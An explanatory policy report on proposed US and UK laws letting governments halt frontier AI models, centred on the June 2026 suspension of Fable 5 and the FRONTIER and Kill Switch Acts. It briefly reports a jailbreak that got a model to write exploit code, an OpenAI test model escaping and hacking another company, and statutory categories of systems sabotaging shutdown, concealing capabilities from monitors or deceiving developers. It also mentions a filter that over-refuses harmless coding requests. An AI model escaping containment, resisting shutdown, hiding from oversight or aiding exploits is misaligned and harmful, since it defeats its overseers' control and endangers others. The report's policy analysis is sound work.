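# Triggers for AI emergency orders: what should have to be shown before a government may halt an AI system

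## What an AI emergency order is and where the law stands

An AI emergency order is a binding government instruction to restrict, suspend or shut down an AI system immediately, before the ordinary legal procedure is complete. Several bills put forward in the US Congress in 2026 would create the power to issue such orders, but none was law as of early December 2026. Members of both houses of the British Parliament have also proposed such a power. Anyone drafting such a law has to decide what must be true before officials may issue an order, and how firmly they must show it. The condition the statute sets is the order's trigger.

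The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, covers any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the bill's two lead sponsors. Training produces a file of learned numbers called the model weights. The weights and the model's architecture together make up the entire working model, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. When a developer keeps its weights private, ordinary customers never get a copy. They send questions over the internet to the developer's servers, which send back answers. Such a developer can obey a shutdown order within hours, but no order to the developer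 can recall weights that somebody has already copied.

Developers and governments run tests, called evaluations, to find out what a model can do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

The mildest emergency order slows a system down. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill of July 2026, would make developers keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or fully shut down their most powerful systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or a shutdown, as Rep. Lieu's office announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). An order can also cut off some users and leave the model running for others. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act before a model is released, by halting its development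 or barring the developer's own staff from using it. A model can do harm even at that stage. In July 2026, an OpenAI model that was still being tested escaped and hacked another AI company, and cutting off customers would not have stopped it.

Under a licensing law, the developer has to earn permission first, while under an emergency order the government has to justify stopping a model that is often already running. The FRONTIER Act puts that burden on the Secretary at an expedited hearing, and even a final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. Fines punish a developer for breaking a rule, but an emergency order is based on danger rather than fault, so a developer that has broken no rules could still receive one. The closest comparison is probably a product recall, but a recall pulls back goods that have already reached buyers and usually doesn't restrict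 work in the maker's laboratory.

### The halt of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The US government has already stopped two frontier models once, and it did so without any AI statute.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

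On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the department had used these letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown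 set out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation against diverting goods to military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

Neither ground fits the order well. The military-intelligence rule concerns a defined set of countries, but the order covered every foreign person. Commerce had also advised industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought the government lacked that power. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, writing before the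 letter became public, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), but the later essay in Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the model's technology. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June to have the order set aside.

The government gave little evidence for the order. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order stemmed from a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw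 the model.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. In its later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government may have had grounds it never published. Still, the central question was whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything new, and no rule required anyone to establish that before the government issued the order.

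The halt led Anthropic to train a new filter during the talks. By the company's own figures, the filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

### Fixed triggers or official discretion

Much of the argument for writing triggers in advance comes from those weeks in June. Before the launch, Anthropic had the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and outside testers attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had said publicly that it expected narrow jailbreaks to turn up, but it could not know that one would be enough for a shutdown. It argued that under such a rule, no frontier developer could launch anything.

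That argument is self-interested, but it has some merit. A developer that cannot tell which finding will bring an order cannot design its product to avoid one. A published trigger gives developers a reason to avoid meeting it, so much of the prevention happens without an order. Their customers gain too, since many had built the models into their own sales platforms and coding tools and lost them overnight. Anthropic has since started work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which officials did not have in June. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it serves, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it.

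Another risk is abuse of power. Before the June order, Anthropic was already feuding with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to treat other models with comparable hacking ability the same way. None of this proves a vendetta, but without an agreed threshold for such orders, even an honest official cannot rebut the suspicion. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who observed that the order rested on no such threshold and no formal testing process. The effects also reached OpenAI, which had received no such order but limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners after a request from the administration.

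The events of June give less support to supporters' claim that fixed triggers would also let a government act faster, since the Commerce Department acted within three days of the launch without any AI trigger. But it lacked a secure legal basis and was lucky to have an export rule it could stretch to fit the case. Such a rule would be little use against a danger that had nothing to do with foreigners.

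The argument for giving officials discretion is that legislators writing a list of dangers in 2026 can include only those they can picture, and the emergency that matters most may not be on it. An official who saw that emergency coming would have to stand by because the facts did not match the text. A missed emergency might also do irreparable harm, whereas Anthropic and its customers lost less than three weeks of service to a false alarm, an order given when there was no danger. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the government's side in a similar way, arguing that if a jailbreak might give foreigners cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits afterwards. On that reading, the system worked as it should when the government issued the June order.

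This is a strong argument for acting on incomplete evidence, but a weaker one for having no standard. A statute can specify a harm without specifying how it might come about, and it can let officials act quickly on a preliminary view so long as the order soon expires. The FRONTIER Act does roughly this, with a provisional order that expires after 45 days. False alarms also do harm. The June order took a product away from hundreds of millions of people, and Rozenshtein noted that a control on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the fault.

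The two camps disagree most about cases outside the definition. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, any federal body seeking to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk may do so only through the Act's emergency section. Supporters of discretion will consider that clause the most dangerous in the bill, while supporters of fixed triggers will want it because, without it, officials could go back to using export law whenever the trigger proved inconvenient.

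### The proposals and their status

The first detailed proposal came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, which published *Preparing for AI security incidents* in September 2025 (summarised by Gevao in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). It concluded that the UK government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis, and recommended giving the government legal authority to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. The Centre wanted these powers included in the government's expected AI bill, whose contents ministers had not yet announced.

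Backbenchers tried a different route, amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In spring 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed an amendment in the Commons that would let ministers shut down dangerous AI systems and the data centres that host them. Eleven MPs supported it and the government did not endorse it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. The bill was at report stage in the Commons in May and was carried over into the new parliamentary session. Sobel later wrote an article for PoliticsHome urging the House of Lords to take his amendment forward in the autumn. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers there. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* covers his proposal but does not mention government backing or a vote.

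Two bills appeared in Congress within days of each other. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led the original FRONTIER Act. It was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Lieu's office presented it partly as a response to events in June, when the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to stop the Anthropic models.

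In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a confidential draft bill that would limit when the government may block a model. A spokesperson confirmed the draft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft has no official standing.

On 19 November the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which included what Jacobs called "targeted emergency authority" (Rep. Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By 4 December it had become a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. In the same week Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, released his MONITOR Act, a licensing bill that would require developers to get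 approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not signed on to the new version. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

They also found the timing in the SAFE draft odd. The Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model without many of the measures meant to distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

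The White House has relied on promises. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to independent audits and internal controls, which leaves the industry to regulate itself (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire the outside auditors.

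## How a trigger clause is built

None of those promises would let an official stop a model. A statute that grants that power must specify which companies and models it covers, what must have happened or be feared, how much harm is enough, who decides, what that person may order, and who can overturn the order. The two House bills of July 2026 settle almost all of these points differently.

Trigger clauses differ most in the condition they set. The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order after determining that "a covered incident has occurred". This is an occurrence trigger, which an official can use only after an event on the statute's list has taken place. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, lets the Secretary of Commerce act on finding that a developer's development, release or internal use of a model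 "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This is a risk trigger, which allows action before anything has gone wrong but requires someone to predict that something will.

### Which developers and models fall under the law

The Kill Switch Act applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, at US market prices for cloud computing. An order can go only to a company that operates such a system (or a product containing one), offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

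The revenue test leaves out a young laboratory with a very capable model and few customers. It may also leave out new models from larger companies. Read literally, the test requires the $500 million to come from "such technology", and a model released in June has no revenue from the year before. On that reading, Fable 5 would have been exempt for its entire first summer. A court would more likely count all of a company's large AI systems together, but a developer fighting an order would have good reason to argue for the literal reading, and the dispute might have to be settled during an emergency.

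In another respect the test favors the government, because a company that never trained a model can still receive an order if it runs a big enough product that uses someone else's. That could be useful when the trouble lies in how one firm has connected a model to, say, a payments system, because the Secretary could stop that product without affecting the model's other customers.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue an emergency order to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. The emergency section has no minimum company size, so the Secretary could stop a start-up with no sales halfway through its first training run. The bill does use size tiers to determine which developers must publish safety plans and hire outside assessors. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over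 three years, and for a "very large" one the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

Both bills let officials adjust the coverage later, though the FRONTIER Act is more rigid. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the Kill Switch Act's definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the bill's figures might soon change. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing, models below the threshold would fall outside the emergency power, and only Congress could extend it to them.

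### What must have happened, or be feared

The Kill Switch Act's list of covered incidents has four entries:

- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- a system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system conceals a capability, intention or action from the mechanisms meant to monitor it or shut it down;
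- a "loss-of-control scenario" arises, which broadly means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (testing in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses) or other structured testing.

Only the second entry requires any harm. A coding agent at a customer's office might fail at one step of a job and hide the failure from the logging software. Even if nobody is hurt and the customer never notices, on the face of the text a covered incident has occurred and the Secretary may issue an order. But if a laboratory's tests showed, the day before a model's release, that it could talk an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, the Secretary could not issue an order, because everything so far would have happened in a test.

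So the list works far better against misbehaving systems than against deliberate misuse. Sabotage of a shutdown, concealment and unintended goals are all early signs that a developer is losing control of a system, and the Secretary could act on any of them before anyone got hurt. If a terrorist got weapons help from a model that was answering questions as instructed, probably none of those three entries would apply. The Secretary would have to rely on the second entry. A court would probably accept that the developer never intended the model's help, but the Secretary would have to wait for ten deaths.

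The Kill Switch Act would almost certainly not have permitted the order against Anthropic. That makes it an odd response to the events of June, though Rep. Lieu's office presented it partly as one. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while probing the model, which looks much like structured testing. The model was doing what they asked, and nobody had died or lost $100 million. An official who wanted Fable 5 switched off on 12 June would still have had to use the export rules.

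The testing exclusion causes trouble in the other direction too. In one of the most alarming incidents of the year, a model that OpenAI was still testing broke out in July and hacked another AI company. It is unclear whether that happened outside structured testing. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", so the government could argue that the test ended when the model got out. The company could reply that the whole episode was part of an evaluation, and the bill doesn't define "other structured testing".

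The FRONTIER Act's trigger has no list of events. It rests on two definitions, one inside the other. An "imminent catastrophic risk" is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A "catastrophic risk", in turn, is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to deaths, injuries or damage above a set size. The model has to do this in one of three ways:

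- by giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Taken together, the two definitions require only that the risk be present or impending, and a risk can be present today even if the disaster is three years off. On this literal reading, the Secretary could halt a model because of a foreseeable danger with no date attached. Most readers would take "imminent catastrophic risk" to mean that a catastrophe is close, and a judge might well do the same, but the statute defines the term, and courts usually follow a statute's definition over a word's everyday meaning. People who mainly fear a missed emergency may be content with the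 literal reading. Anyone worried about false alarms should want the definition rewritten so that the harm itself has to be near.

The three routes narrow the trigger again. If engineers at a power company black out a region by following a model's confident but wrong advice, the bill does not count this as a catastrophic risk, however large the damage. The model did not make a weapon, evade anyone's control or act without human supervision. The Kill Switch Act handles this case better, at least after the event, because it covers any unintended conduct that causes enough harm.

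The FRONTIER Act also contains a list of events, similar to the Kill Switch Act's. It includes theft of model weights, loss of control, a model's deception of its own developer, and actual harm from a catastrophic risk. But this list decides only what developers must report. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the FRONTIER Act posted to the forum LessWrong, argues that the government would therefore hear about many incidents that did no harm but could act only on very large dangers. That reading seems right. If a model slipped out of its developer's control for an afternoon, the developer would have to report it within days, but the Secretary would still have to show that dozens of lives or a billion dollars were at stake before acting.

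The usual argument for an occurrence trigger is that a judge can check whether an event happened, whereas nobody can check a prediction until it is too late. Also, if the government stops a model because of a prediction and no disaster follows, nobody can tell afterwards whether the order prevented one or there was never any danger, so an official who is always too cautious might never be proved wrong.

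But some of the Kill Switch Act's trigger events are hard for a court to establish. To find that a system concealed an "intention", someone has to decide what the system intended, and experts may disagree about that as much as they would about a forecast. The ten deaths are easy to count, though someone still has to show that the model caused them, and an order issued after them comes too late to prevent them.

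### How much harm is enough

A harm threshold is the number of deaths or injuries, or the amount of damage, specified in a trigger. The Kill Switch Act sets its threshold at ten deaths or $100 million, counting harm that has already happened. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, but that harm only has to be feared. The Kill Switch Act's lower figures therefore don't necessarily make its trigger easier to meet.

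Whether an occurrence trigger is met depends almost entirely on the number. If the threshold is ten deaths, nine are not enough. In a risk trigger, the likelihood of harm matters at least as much as its size, and the FRONTIER Act gives no figure for likelihood. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 60 people clears the threshold of 50, and so does a near certainty of killing 60. Only the word "material" might distinguish the two cases. Defining "material" would probably change more decisions than lowering the threshold from 50 people to 20.

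The two bills also count casualties differently. The Kill Switch Act counts only deaths, so a chemical release that killed five people and put 200 in hospital would not meet its casualty threshold, though it might meet the damage threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts deaths and serious injuries together, so a risk of the same release would be well above its threshold. The Kill Switch Act has the lower threshold for monetary damage. A $300 million cyberattack that a system carried out against its developer's wishes would be three times what that Act requires, but too small for the FRONTIER Act unless there was reason to expect much worse.

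The Kill Switch Act does not define "economic damages." If the phrase includes lost business, a bad software failure at a few big customers could cause $100 million in damages without endangering anyone. The FRONTIER Act refers to damage to or loss of property and excludes falls in share value, so a stock market panic about AI could not by itself justify an order.

The FRONTIER Act also requires all the harm to come from a single incident. The June discussion draft did not include this condition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The condition matters most for small-scale misuse. If criminals used one model for a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each, the harm would total $2 billion, but the government would have to argue that the frauds were one incident.

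The FRONTIER Act excludes any risk from information that the public can already get in much the same form, but only if the information is available "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. This exclusion would not have helped Anthropic in the June dispute, because the weaker AI models it pointed to in defence of Fable 5 are foundation models too. Its lawyers would have had to rely instead on the weapons route, which covers only help "that is not publicly available", and argue that anything a cheap public chatbot can do is publicly available. The exclusion's wording is stricter, since under it every model could count as dangerous even if all the others provided the same information.

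### Which of the five candidate triggers each bill admits

Legislators have five obvious candidates for a trigger: the results of evaluations, serious incidents, loss of control, stolen model weights, and warnings from intelligence agencies or developers. The Kill Switch Act allows some of these as triggers and excludes the others. Under the FRONTIER Act, none is enough alone, but most can serve as evidence for the Secretary's finding.

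| Candidate trigger | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | No | Yes, as evidence of the risk |
| Serious incident | Yes, at ten deaths or $100 million | Yes, if the danger continues |
| Loss of control | Yes, with no harm needed | Yes, if harm on the bill's scale could follow |
| Stolen model weights | No, unless the model itself gets hold of them | No, in most cases |
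| Warning from an agency or developer | No | Yes, as evidence of the risk |

The FRONTIER Act gets a "no" for stolen weights, even though theft of weights is high on its list of reportable incidents. The Secretary must find that the danger comes from the developer's own "development, deployment, or internal use" of the model, and after a theft it comes from the thief's copy. The bill's general definition of catastrophic risk mentions a developer's "storage" of a model, but the emergency section does not, so poor security alone would not seem to justify an order. The Secretary might still have a case if the developer's continued use of the model were giving the thieves a way back in.

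A serious incident under the FRONTIER Act has a similar limit. If a model has caused a disaster but the danger is over, no risk is present or impending, so the Secretary has no ground for an order. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary can issue an order once a covered incident has occurred, even if the developer fixed the fault the same evening. Only the requirement that the order be proportionate to the incident's "nature and immediacy" would restrain the Secretary.

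### Who makes the finding

Each bill gives the decision to one member of the cabinet. In one, the Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the department's cyber-defence arm. In another, the Secretary of Commerce would have to consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but could overrule that official, who would presumably know far more about the subject than the Secretary.

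The Kill Switch Act requires little justification for an order. The Secretary must send Congress a report on the incident, the determination and the actions ordered, but the Act sets no deadline. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to put the factual basis and main reasons for a finding in writing. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, it must apply them and attach the result. The Secretary can issue a provisional order before these steps, based on a preliminary view of the danger.

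The Secretary of Homeland Security may also learn of an incident late. A developer would have 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it, while the FRONTIER Act's limit is 72 hours. Fifteen days is a long time for an emergency power, and the government would often have to rely on news reports, its own intelligence or the victims to find out sooner.

An outside body can also start the process under the FRONTIER Act. Very large developers would have to retain an independent verification organization, a licensed assessor with access to their models and records. If the assessor concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary doesn't have to agree or issue an order. Smaller developers have no such assessor, even though the emergency power covers them.

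### What the order may require

The Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary order action in proportion to the incident. Its examples are stopping the system from running, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting the system down, all of which concern a system in operation. The words "may include" leave room for other measures, and the government might argue that they cover a halt to training, but nothing in the text plainly permits one. The FRONTIER Act expressly permits a halt to training, since it covers development and internal use as well as release.

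The Secretary of Commerce could also limit an order to certain people, purposes or channels of access. Unless the order provides otherwise, it would extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. This would keep a developer from avoiding the order by retraining the model slightly and renaming it.

A developer that receives a Kill Switch order must preserve the model weights and the records of how the system behaved, tell users about the order where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review. Preserving the weights is sensible because investigators will want to study the model that caused the trouble, and the developer will want it back if the alarm turns out to be false.

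A Kill Switch order has no end date. It lasts until the Secretary withdraws it or a court strikes it down, and the bill contains no test for when a system has become safe enough to restart. FRONTIER orders, by contrast, lapse after a fixed time unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The lack of an end date or restart test is a real weakness because the trigger depends only on whether an incident has occurred, which repairing the model cannot change. A developer that has completely repaired its model still has to hope that the Secretary or a judge will think the order no longer proportionate.

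Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day under the Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act's fine is half that, but anyone who wilfully breaks an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

Elsewhere the Kill Switch Act does refer to risk. When the Secretary writes rules on the shutdown equipment that companies must maintain, one option to consider is a graduated set of measures for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident". So the drafters had thought about acting before an incident, but they included the idea in the rules about equipment and not in the power to give orders.

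### Who reviews the order

Suppose a Kill Switch order reaches a developer at noon on a Monday. The company has 48 hours, until noon on Wednesday, to ask the Secretary to reconsider. Asking does not suspend the order, so the model stays off. The Secretary has five days to rule, so a request filed at the deadline could remain undecided until the following Monday. If there is no ruling by then, the request counts as refused under the law.

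The developer can also challenge the order in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, which hears many cases against government agencies. It must file within 60 days of the date of the order. The text doesn't require the developer to petition the Secretary first, so it could probably go straight to court.

Treating silence as refusal helps the company in that the Secretary can't delay the matter indefinitely by never replying, and the company learns the outcome within a week or so. But the rule also lets the Secretary turn down a petition without giving reasons, and the official who judges the petition is the one who gave the order. Reconsideration is therefore probably a weak check on error unless the developer has new facts to offer.

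That leaves the court, and the bill gives it almost no instructions. The bill sets no deadline for a decision, no rule on what evidence the company may see and no standard of proof the government must meet to show that an incident occurred. General administrative law would fill some of these gaps, but a developer might still spend weeks without its main product while lawyers argued about which documents the Secretary had to hand over.

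The FRONTIER Act gives a developer a better chance to answer the case against it than the Kill Switch Act does, but slower access to a court. The developer can get a hearing inside the department, see the information the Secretary relied on and require the Secretary to justify the order. However, except on constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until a final one has replaced it, which may take more than a month. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company can go to a judge on the first day but may not know what case it has to answer.

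### Anthropic's draft, which puts a judge first

In both bills an official gives the order and a court may review it later. Under the confidential draft that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in the autumn, the court would decide first. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains how it would work. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case that the model poses a risk. It could not rely solely on an independent evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

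Those two words could change the outcome of many cases, because the evidence about a new model is likely to be thin and technical. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge may overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. An order from a sensible official with respectable evidence will usually survive that test, even before a judge who would have decided differently. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge's own opinion of the danger decides the case, so evidence that would convince a reasonable official might not convince the court.

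Critics said the bar was far too high. Hashim called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected to the instructions to the judge. The draft requires the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but does not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Calvin also objected to a clause that would stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. The July FRONTIER Act also overrides some state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, but it does not bar such suspensions.

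Critics also objected to other parts of the draft. Its evaluators would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim did say that the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that break out of containment, and the automation of AI research.

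After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the language overriding state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems. His reply did little to defend the court procedure, which is the part that matters most for emergencies.

There is still a case for making the government persuade a judge first. That requirement would have forced it to produce its evidence in June, and judges can act quickly when they have to. American courts issue temporary restraining orders within hours. The lopsided list of harms is hard to defend. When a court considers an ordinary injunction, it weighs the damage on both sides, including the damage from doing nothing. Anthropic's drafters could have kept the judge and added one sentence requiring the same balance. Their omission gives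 some support to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes as saying that the company fears rules against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone.

### The wording of the later proposals

In the announcement accompanying the November outline of the SAFE AI Act, Rep. Jacobs said the bill would let the government stop dangerous models "when they pose a serious and immediate danger". This sounds like a risk trigger, but it is a sponsor's description, and a statute might use other words. If the statute did use these words, officials would have more freedom than under the FRONTIER Act to decide how much harm justifies an order, because "serious" is a lower standard than "catastrophic" and has no number attached. They would have less freedom over how far ahead to look, because "immediate" is stricter than "present or impending". Any of the five candidates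 could count as evidence under such a trigger.

The December draft of the SAFE AI Act would create a separate power over releases. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, according to Hashim and colleagues. Government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before any use, including internal use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require developers to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Ordinary regulation of this kind could do much of what an emergency order does, so the emergency trigger would matter mainly for dangers that the tests had missed.

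Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further in that direction, since under a licensing law the government can stop a release by withholding approval. It would still need a trigger for models already in use, because their developers already have licences. Schiff's office introduced the bill on 3 December as oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development", in a release carried by Targeted News Service. That phrase describes the bill's purpose, but an official could not use it as a test for issuing an order.

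Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act still relies on independent verification organizations. The clearest change from the July version is that it no longer overrides stronger state laws, as Hashim and colleagues report. In August Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had co-sponsored the July bill, called for new language on containment, the measures that keep a model inside the systems where its developer put it. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he was responding to the July breakout, whose victim was the AI company Hugging Face. His request is understandable, because under the July text a breakout is grounds for an order only if it points to harm on the scale of 50 people or $1 billion, and a model that hacks one company may not meet that threshold.

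In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce an AI kill-switch bill, alongside a proposal from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect any of the three to move soon.

The American texts all direct orders at a company that makes or runs a model, whereas Sobel's amendment in Britain also covers data centres that host "dangerous" systems. An order to a data centre works no matter who owns the model, so British ministers could use it against a stolen copy running on a rented server in Britain, or against a foreign developer that ignored them. The order would also cut off every other customer in the building, which is a good reason to define "dangerous" before anyone has to use the power.

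## Evaluation results as a trigger

An order based on evaluation results could come before a model harms anyone, because a laboratory can test the model before anyone outside has used it. The AI Kill Switch Act gives up this advantage by excluding anything that happens in structured testing, while the July text of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce treat test results as evidence. Which approach is wiser depends mostly on how much a test can prove.

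### From a test to a legal finding

Suppose officials fear that a model could help someone with little training break into a hospital's computer network. That fear is too vague to test until evaluators decide who the attacker is, what he already knows and how much help would be worrying. Different choices would produce different tests, and officials would learn almost nothing from a hacking test about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

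The evaluators then build tasks. For hacking, these might be fifty practice networks with planted weaknesses, each hiding a file that only a successful intruder can read. The tasks stand in for real attacks, since no evaluator would let a model attack a working hospital. For biological weapons, the tasks are less realistic because evaluators have to use exam questions or harmless laboratory work.

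The next step is elicitation, which means trying to draw out the model's best performance. A model that fails when asked to break into a computer system may succeed with better instructions, hacking tools, more time or a little extra training. Evaluators have to try all of these because a determined criminal would.

An evaluation is easy to score if it tests whether the model reads a hidden file. If the task is to write a laboratory plan, an expert has to grade it, and another expert may disagree with the grade.

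Finally, the evaluators compare the score with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20 networks out of 50 and the model breaks into 23. That result matters only if somebody has shown that models scoring above 20 make real attacks easier than they already were. Showing this requires comparing what an attacker can do with the model to what the same attacker could do with a search engine or an older model. The halt of Fable 5 in June left open whether the model made attacks easier in this sense.

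An official can now write that the model gives novices serious help in attacking networks. If the developer sues, a court has to decide whether that finding is justified. The developer can dispute any step that led to it, but its lawyers would probably challenge the tasks and the threshold, where the evaluators had to rely most on their own judgment.

### The thresholds that developers set for themselves

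*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) notes that dangerous-capability evaluations commonly trigger safety plans prepared in advance. Frontier developers already set out these plans in published safety frameworks.

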